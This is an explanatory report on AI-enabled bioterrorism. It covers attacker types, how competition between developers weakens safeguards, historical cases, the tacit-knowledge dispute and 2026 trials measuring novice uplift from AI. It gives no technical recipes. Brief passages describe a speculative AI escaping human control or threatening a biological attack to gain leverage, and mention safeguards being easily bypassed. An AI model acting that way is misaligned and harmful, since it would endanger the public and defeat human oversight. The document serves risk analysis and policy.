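# AI-enabled bioterrorism in a world of competing advanced AI systems

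## What AI-enabled bioterrorism means and how competition affects it

Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of germs, such as viruses and bacteria, to make people ill or kill them. This is roughly the US National Library of Medicine's definition. The definition on INTERPOL's *Bioterrorism* page also covers toxins and attacks on animals and plants, and adds that the attacker intends to intimidate or coerce a government or a population for political or social ends. Work on AI tends to leave out this motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists "simply disturbed individuals" among the likely attackers, alongside organised terrorist groups.

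AI-enabled bioterrorism is a biological attack in which an AI system helps with part of the work, such as explaining, planning or designing. Experts disagree about how much this help adds to the danger. That depends partly on whether one developer builds AI and sets the rules for everyone, or many companies and states compete to build it.

Many biological agents, such as anthrax, harm only the people who come into contact with them, so the damage depends on how much the attacker can make and spread. A contagious pathogen can keep spreading without further effort from the attacker, because each case can cause more cases. If every infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round of infection. Some outbreaks die out early. The toll of the others depends on the pathogen, how people mix and travel, and how quickly health authorities respond.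 A few people with modest means could therefore, in principle, do damage on the scale of a war.

Authors who warn of a biological "catastrophe" may have in mind events that differ a thousandfold in size. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the non-profit GovAI, counts an outbreak as an epidemic once a transmissible pathogen has caused more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The 2009 swine flu meets this definition, but the 2001 anthrax letters do not. At the other extreme, *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) covers events that could damage civilisation badly enough to endanger its long-term survival. Covid-19 falls in between, with around fifteen million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, according to World Health Organization figures in *For the Good of the Globe*.

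### Four possible attackers

Righetti focuses on lone attackers and groups of up to five people who are not directed by a terrorist organisation or state. They are among the least able attackers today, so AI has the most room to make a difference. Many would be novices, with little or no laboratory training. Novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI, while limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back.

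An organised group can divide the work and pay for equipment. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Chan and colleagues expect such groups to gain more from the same information because they have the people and premises to act on it.

State programmes have more of both. Righetti collects cost estimates ranging from about $30 million for South Africa's former programme to $35 billion for the Soviet Union's. AI may add proportionally less to a state's abilities because the state's scientists are already skilled, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more there, in absolute terms, than anywhere else. They also single out insiders, who can belong to any of these categories and whose legitimate access lets them bypass many checks.

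The remaining possibility is an AI system that acts without human direction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for the wider scenario in which people lose control of AI. The system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and operate somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, the report described early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. It also noted that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so these judgements date quickly. For a biological attack, an AI system acting on its own would also need people or laboratory robots to do the physical work.

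### The risk equation and what AI could change

For human attackers, the expected harm in a year is the product of four quantities:

*the number of people who want to attack × the share who are able × the share who are not stopped × the harm a successful attack does*

Righetti uses a more detailed version with six parameters and separate figures for people with different levels of scientific training. The equation works best for individuals and small groups. It is harder to apply to states and AI systems, because there are few of them and each one's choice may depend on what the others do.

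The usual explanation for why biological attacks are rare is that the second factor is small: the work is difficult, so few people even try. Because the factors multiply, the risk would quadruple if AI doubled both the share of would-be attackers who are able and the share who escape detection. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the existing defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Removing one slice raises the risk somewhat, and removing several can raise it a great deal.

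Most research has looked at the share who are able, and at large language models in particular. Developers train these AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers use the word *uplift* for how much better someone does a task with AI than with the other resources they already have, such as the internet. Experiments on real weapons could break laws and treaties, so researchers often measure uplift on harmless tasks that call for similar skills.

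The evidence is mixed on whether AI makes bioweapons easier to develop. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of the experts on a test of troubleshooting for virology laboratories. Chan and colleagues caution that a good score on such a test does not establish that anyone could carry out an experiment from start to finish. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security experts, and 70% said that AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. The survey measures opinion, and the respondents had to rely on the same mixed evidence.

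*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that if AI assistants give orders of magnitude more people the necessary skills, the risks will also grow by orders of magnitude. This follows only if the people who gain these skills are as willing to attack, and as likely to escape detection, as those who already have them. Righetti assumes that people with less training attempt attacks at a lower rate, and in that model the risk grows by a smaller factor than the number of capable people. But Righetti also assumes that AI would raise the share of less-trained people who try, so willingness to attack may not stay fixed.

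Biological design tools could increase the harm from a successful attack. These are AI models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or propose new ones. The best-known related model is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. While language models mostly spread skills that experts already have, design tools could help the most skilled attackers produce something worse than any known pathogen.

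*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, treats the two kinds of model as separate threats and describes the published accounts of how they might add to biological risk as theoretical. The two have since become less distinct. Developers are attaching chat interfaces to design tools, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software, can now operate some of these tools for a user. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much this helps a novice.

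Like much research on pathogens, both kinds of AI are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Defenders can use AI to reduce the last two factors of the equation. Bengio and colleagues think better detection of pathogens and faster development of vaccines and drugs are probably a key part of the answer, because the safeguards on AI models are imperfect. Another defence is synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check customers' orders and identities.

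Whether these defences can keep up with attackers depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with preventing or surviving an attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that attackers have the advantage. One reason to agree is that a vaccine takes time to pass trials and reach millions of people, while an outbreak can start from a single case. The claim is weaker for defences in place before an attack, such as measures that reduce the spread of germs indoors.

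### Three effects of competition

In a multipolar world, several rival actors hold advanced AI and none can overrule the rest, so one developer can supply help that another refuses to give. The leading companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with additional safeguards for biology. Bengio and colleagues describe these safeguards as precautions, because the companies' tests had not shown that the models would help a novice make a weapon but could not rule it out.

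One common safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. A classifier protects only the product it is attached to, so someone refused by one company's model can ask another company's. If the second model is as capable and less careful, the refusal delays them by only a few minutes. Refusing still does some good when the alternatives are clearly less capable.

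Open-weight models make the problem harder because anyone can download, run and alter them, including the parts that produce refusals, and the developer cannot recall them. Competition also affects how a company judges its own release. It may consider only the marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds beyond what is already available. If a rival has just released something similar, the marginal risk will be small. But every developer can make this argument, and many small increases can add up to a large one for which no single company feels responsible.

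Competition also spreads capabilities as rivals catch up. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer builds a design tool with dangerous uses, and a much broader set of actors could build a similar one within six to twelve months and might release it openly. That interval is an assumption of the scenario, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, caution by the leading developer only delays the danger, and the value of the delay depends on how defenders use the time.

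Biological design tools are already widespread. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The same analysis examined 57 leading tools closely and rated 23% as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which is only about eight tools, so the percentages rest on small numbers. A separate survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

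Finally, states or AI systems may themselves seek biological weapons. A government that suspects a rival of having a secret programme has a reason to start its own, so Yassif and colleagues want policy to address states' intentions as well as their capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses terrorism alongside competition between states and warns that AI could enable terrorists to carry out large attacks of a kind once limited to states. The reasoning about AI systems is more speculative. As more developers join a race, it becomes more likely that one of them will deploy a system with harmful goals, and such a system might threaten a biological attack to gain leverage over people or other AIs.

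### The Biological Weapons Convention

International law already forbids states from seeking these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its 189 member states have agreed never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. They must not help anyone else obtain such weapons, and they must prevent their development on their own territory. The treaty does not bind terrorists directly, but this last duty requires states to stop them from developing biological weapons.

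The Convention has no system for verifying that members comply. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated this on 7 December 2026 and added that it has no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A member that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the resolution. Dual-use research would make compliance hard to check even with a verification system, since weapons work and medical work need much of the same equipment.

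Guterres was addressing a working group that member states set up in 2022, when they ended a 21-year deadlock and put verification back on the agenda. The group's last scheduled session began that day in Geneva. Most of its draft report was settled by August, but the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement, as CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records. The clauses on verification concern only what future discussions might cover, so even if members adopt them at their 2027 review conference, inspections would need a further agreement.

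## Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters: what limited past attackers

Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and release anthrax or another airborne biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack, made several attempts in Japan in the early 1990s. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in the United States. The cult had far more money and people, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths, while the letters killed five people. Much of the debate over how hard bioterrorism is, and how much AI could change that, starts from these two cases.

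### Aum Shinrikyo

In the mid-1980s Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, opened the Tokyo yoga studio that grew into the cult. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, and later that they should bring it about. The cult's violence escalated gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. The next year members killed one of the dead man's friends, who wanted to leave the cult, and then a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

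Bleek attributes the cult's turn to mass killing to its failure in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. That year they released what they had made near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, among other places. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. In 1993 the cult tried again with both anthrax and botulinum toxin, and failed again. Neighbours complained about the smell from one release and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's sarin attack. That attack killed 13 people and injured 6,252, according to *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011).

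Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed even though the cult had money and scientists. The cult spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons. The programme's head had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

The most detailed inquiry came from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They interviewed imprisoned Aum members over three years and published their findings in 2011. Before then, Bleek writes, apparently no one had questioned key members in detail about the biological programme, because Japanese investigators cared more about the chemical weapons that had killed people.

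Danzig and colleagues blame much of the cult's failure on how it was run. The leaders did most of the key work themselves, which helped keep it secret but cut them off from people with the skills they needed. Asahara could start and fund a programme on his own authority, but the people he put in charge were often poor judges of whether it was working. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had already argued that a paranoid and fantasy-prone cult is a bad place for sound scientific judgement.

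The programme's head had studied viruses, and Bleek notes that he lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. Danzig made the same point when he presented the findings. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) records him saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

The cult's chemical programme had the same leaders, secrecy and motive as its biological programme, but it produced a weapon that killed people. Bad organisation therefore cannot fully explain the biological failures. Danzig and colleagues call the reasons for the difference complex, but conclude that chemical weapons are probably easier for terrorists to develop than biological ones.

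The police also slowed the cult down, largely by accident. In autumn 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and did not resume biological work until 1992. Danzig and colleagues conclude that even occasional police pressure can seriously disrupt such a programme, whether or not it deters anyone.

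Asahara's own explanation for the failure was that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the US government set such a trap, but agrees that biological attacks are harder than people often suggest. The cult faced so many obstacles that removing any one of them would probably not have let it succeed. But Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and a more competent group might do better.

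### The anthrax letters

The first letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the 11 September attacks, and went to NBC News and the *New York Post*. Letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy followed on 9 October. Investigators believe at least one more went to the Florida publishing company where the first victim, the photo editor Robert Stevens, worked. At least 22 people caught anthrax, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The five who died were Stevens, two postal workers, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

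The anthrax letters caused disruption far beyond the casualties. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The letters contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one large sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

The FBI and the US Postal Inspection Service spent seven years on the case and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses. Suspicion fell publicly on Steven Hatfill, a former government researcher, before genetic evidence led investigators to rule him out. In 2007 they traced the anthrax to a batch kept by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. The Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010, concluding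 that he had acted alone.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence at the FBI's request. It found genetic similarities that fitted the FBI's account but did not rule out other sources, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). Its chair, Alice Gast, told reporters the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The committee did not examine the rest of the investigation and took no position on Ivins's guilt. The FBI and the Department of Justice replied that the science had given them a critical lead, and continued to name Ivins as the attacker.

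If investigators are right that Ivins sent the letters, he had almost everything that the cult lacked. He had spent his career on this one bacterium, and the Department of Justice counted him among the very few anthrax researchers in the country able to make what was in the letters, so an AI system would have had little to teach him. He could also keep his work secret easily, because his job gave him a legitimate reason to be in the laboratory and he needed no accomplices.

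Ivins's employer, the Army, had a better chance of stopping him. A panel set up by a federal judge concluded that his long history of mental illness should have kept him from getting a security clearance and working with dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare. Ivins had not disclosed the illness on medical forms, and officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour, The Washington Times (2011) reported. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. It took away his access to the anthrax strain only in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house, according to CBS News.

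In explaining his motive, the Department of Justice emphasised that his vaccine programme was close to failure and that the attacks revived it, while the panel pointed to revenge and a wish for personal and professional recognition. Neither motive requires many deaths, and the first letters included an instruction to take penicillin. The death toll is therefore a poor guide to how many people someone with the same skills could kill if they wanted to kill as many as possible.

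### The case for tacit knowledge and rare intent

Many experts infer from these cases that two things have protected the public: an attack requires tacit knowledge, which the cult could not buy, and hardly anyone who has that knowledge wants to use it for an attack. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, yet attacks are extremely rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 letters caused deaths.

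Few people want to carry out an attack, few are able to, and the two groups barely overlap. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI could increase that overlap. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says that most individual attackers are disturbed people, and that the unskilled ones might have had the most to gain if AI made mass killing much easier. AI could raise the risk without making anyone more violent, by giving skills to some of the people who already have the intent.

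The historical record is too thin to show how strong the existing protection is. Even if every serious attempt had a one-in-three chance of causing mass casualties, there would be a 44% chance (⅔ × ⅔) that two independent attempts would both fall short. The list of 42 incidents adds less than it seems to, because lists like this include hoaxes and threats. It may also leave out real attempts that failed unnoticed. The authorities missed the cult's releases in 1990, and might never have learned of them if the sarin attack had not led to arrests. If other failures also went unnoticed, attacks are harder than the known cases suggest, but more people want to carry them out.

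Neither case involved a disease that spreads easily from person to person, so they provide little direct evidence about the deliberate epidemics that cause the most concern today.

State programmes show that a determined organisation can acquire the tacit knowledge, given enough time and people. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes how the secret Soviet programme moved production of an anthrax weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there had detailed instructions and samples, but they could not make the weapon until its designers came to work alongside them. Even then, they needed three more years to adapt the process to the new site. The effort succeeded after five years in total. A small group in hiding may be unable to do the same. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, also by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives the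 need for secrecy as one of the main reasons, because it restricts the spread of knowledge inside a programme.

To bring in a specialist, the cult had to trust another person with the plan. A group that can put its questions to an AI model may not have to take that risk, although the company that runs the model may be watching for such questions. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues say that AI systems can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and help users troubleshoot over live video and audio. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* had warned that skills that were once barriers may become more widespread, but it called the evidence limited and contested.

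Aum Shinrikyo's successes came after or alongside serious failures, so Danzig and colleagues advise treating a failed attempt as a warning that the group may eventually succeed if it keeps trying.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, a US research organisation, they argue that safety assessments which rely on this protection may create a false sense of security. An assessor who wrongly assumes that a novice will get stuck in the laboratory can rate a model as safe even if it explains everything else very well. They conclude that AI models available in 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

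Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the University of Virginia, traces the idea in the natural sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued in the 1960s that science depends on know-how passed on through practice and tradition as well as explicit methods. Under the definition that Brent and McKelvey use, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can put it into words. They break laboratory skill down into separate abilities and argue that an AI model can give useful guidance on each. On this view, much of what people call tacit has simply not been written down, and a model that can write it down removes the barrier.

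Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this kind of definition as too narrow. Some skills are unconscious. An expert may not know that a particular habit makes an experiment work, and others learn it only by working beside that person for a long time. Other knowledge belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation works. No individual has all of this knowledge, and a weapons programme needs different skills at each stage. A novice with an AI adviser would also struggle to notice when the advice was wrong.

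Skill in one field may not carry over to another. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists made sarin, but its biological programme failed under a virologist who was trying to work with bacteria. If doctoral training in a neighbouring branch of biology was not enough, success in another science is weak evidence that a person could succeed in biology. This matters for the RAND argument, which draws partly on a technical project outside biology.

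The counterexample is limited because the cult had no patient adviser to consult at every step. Some of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objections also depend on how good the models are. For example, undetected errors in the advice will matter less as models make fewer of them. But people would still need practice, even with better answers. Brent and McKelvey based their conclusion on the guidance that models gave, so it doesn't show how well a novice could act on that guidance.

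They want developers to use tests that cover all the main elements of a successful technical project, but they add that better tests may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather start by observing scientists who use AI in real experiments, to see where it helps and where they still get stuck. Two trials published in 2026 addressed the dispute more directly by measuring how well novices perform with AI, both on screen and in the laboratory.

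## Two trials published in 2026: AI help for novices on screen and in the laboratory

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment on whether a chatbot helps people prepare a biological attack. Much of the earlier worry came from examples of chatbots giving alarming answers, which could not show uplift because the same information might be easy to find with a search engine. RAND and OpenAI therefore compared people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet.

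In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 15 teams of three people to play attackers such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. There was no statistically significant difference in scores between plans written with and without a chatbot.

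OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of 50 biology experts and 50 students, who worked alone for up to five hours on questions about the stages of an attack. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

These results were reassuring because they suggested that chatbots added little to what anyone could already find online. RAND went further in its press release, concluding that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of terrorists or other non-state groups using biological weapons. Walsh (2024), who quotes this line in a commentary for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks it may overstate the findings. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan and OpenAI had tested whether they could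 find information, but neither had tested whether anyone could carry out the work. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful.

Both studies were also small. Partway through, RAND added a team with a lot of chatbot experience, which scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND took this as a sign that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to AI. With only 15 teams, such differences between teams could easily hide a modest effect of the chatbots. OpenAI's result depended partly on a statistical correction that raised the threshold for significance. Critics objected to the correction, and Walsh writes that the gains would have been significant without it.

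### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial that observed people attempting laboratory work to find out whether AI helped them. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the trial and recruited 153 novices. Earlier published studies of this kind had involved ten people at most. Most of the novices were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of work.

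The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial could measure help that the companies would block for the public. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked on five standard laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, but no instruction in the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

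Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three tasks it considered central. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, about 76% of trials like this one would produce a result at least as favourable to AI. The result therefore gives no sign that AI helped people complete all three tasks.

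Most experts had expected a different result. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. They overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner.

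### What the laboratory figures can and cannot exclude

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that AI has no effect, especially when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. The actual rates were so low that the trial was likely to miss even a fairly large effect. By the team's own calculation, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When success is rare, doubling the odds comes close to doubling the success rate.)

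The AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

To get a more precise estimate, the team combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. This gave them much more data, because far more people completed individual tasks than the whole core sequence. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

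These intervals make it unlikely that AI models from mid-2025 tripled novices' success, but they are consistent with a doubling, no benefit, or a slight hindrance. At the upper limit for the core tasks, a success rate of 6.6% would rise to about 15%, so most novices would still fail. But a doubling would double the expected harm in the risk equation, so an effect too small for this trial to detect could still matter. The team decided on the combined analysis only after seeing the results, which is a reason to give it less weight, although other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar overall estimates.

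AI also seemed to help people get further before they got stuck. When the team divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. The steps follow one another, so anyone who gets past an early one has a better chance at the next, which makes this weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The difference was larger, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

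Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. Success in the trial therefore fell far short of the ability to make a weapon. Other features made the work harder. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the tasks at home, whereas an attacker might keep trying for years. It isn't clear whether these differences made the work easier or harder overall, or whether they would change the advantage that AI gives.

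### The trial on screen

The same generation of models helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study used eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or problems). Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered questions on six of the benchmarks, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

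Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. This figure is an odds ratio, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than a ratio of success rates would. Its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, excludes 1, the value that would indicate no effect. Accuracy rose roughly three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a large improvement, but novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong.

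Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI.

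The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so these scores do not show that novices would beat experts who had the same tools. They also do not show that the novices had become experts. On the molecular biology test, AI models working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of the novices using AI. Most of the skill came from the models, and the novices often failed to make full use of it.

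AI gave no advantage on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology problem, where novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the scientific paper behind the problem, and they suspect AI made no difference because nobody had to search for it. If so, part of AI's benefit on the other benchmarks may have come from finding the right source quickly. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

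The study has other limits. The results on six of the benchmarks come from only ten people, though each answered many questions. Participants also knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants who used AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards barely hindered anyone. This figure is weak evidence about how the safeguards would work against someone planning an attack, because it counts people who did not mention a problem and comes from a study made up of test questions.

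### Why AI helped more on screen than in the laboratory

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two trials the most rigorous attempts yet to assess this risk empirically. The trials are hard to compare directly because they measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, while Hong and colleagues' main measure gave credit only to participants who finished all three core tasks.

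The combined estimate from the laboratory, a gain of 1.42 times, is a fairer comparison with the gain of about three and a half times on screen. If novices without AI have an accuracy of 5%, the screen trial's interval corresponds to an improvement of between 2.4 and 5.3 times. That barely overlaps with the laboratory interval, which ends at 2.62, so how the researchers measured success probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

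The obvious explanation is that answering questions is different from working with one's hands. Chan and colleagues interpret the two trials this way in their review, and suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had AI came to believe that it was helping them less, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

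This seems to support the view that tacit knowledge protects the public, but other results from the trial complicate it. The team had expected one task to be hard for novices because scientists traditionally learn the skills for it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. So at least some of what people call tacit knowledge can be learned in a few weeks from videos and practice.

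The models also often gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit whose researchers had also worked on the screen trial. They looked closely at a task that began with a decision participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making this decision correctly. Only 12 of them (about 21%) went on to complete the task, so the hands-on work appeared to be the main obstacle.

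The notebooks showed that only 29 people had gone into their last attempt with an approach that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. That figure is too high for a typical novice if the 29 were more capable than the rest, which they may have been. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that mistakes by the models explain part of the disappointing result, but add that nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the laboratory anyway. Still, the finding weakens the argument that physical skill alone held the AI group back.

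Some people also used the models poorly. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have commented on photographs of their work. Experts write many benchmark questions, and they know the technical terms and which details to include, but a novice may ask a vague question and not notice that the answer is wrong.

Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much people used AI and how well they did on the one task with enough successes to analyse. The heaviest users should have done best if poor use were the whole explanation, but they may have been asking for help because they were stuck, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from using the models well. The team suggests that benchmarks may exaggerate how much AI helps untrained people, and that the trial may underestimate what more practised novices could do.

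### Newer models and the lag in testing

Both trials used models that are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes seen in the 2025 conversations, and handle badly written questions much better. They therefore think future trials could find greater uplift. This is reasonable because wrong advice and poor questions were among the things that held novices back. But they tested only the models' advice, and measuring how much difference better advice makes would require another laboratory trial with people.

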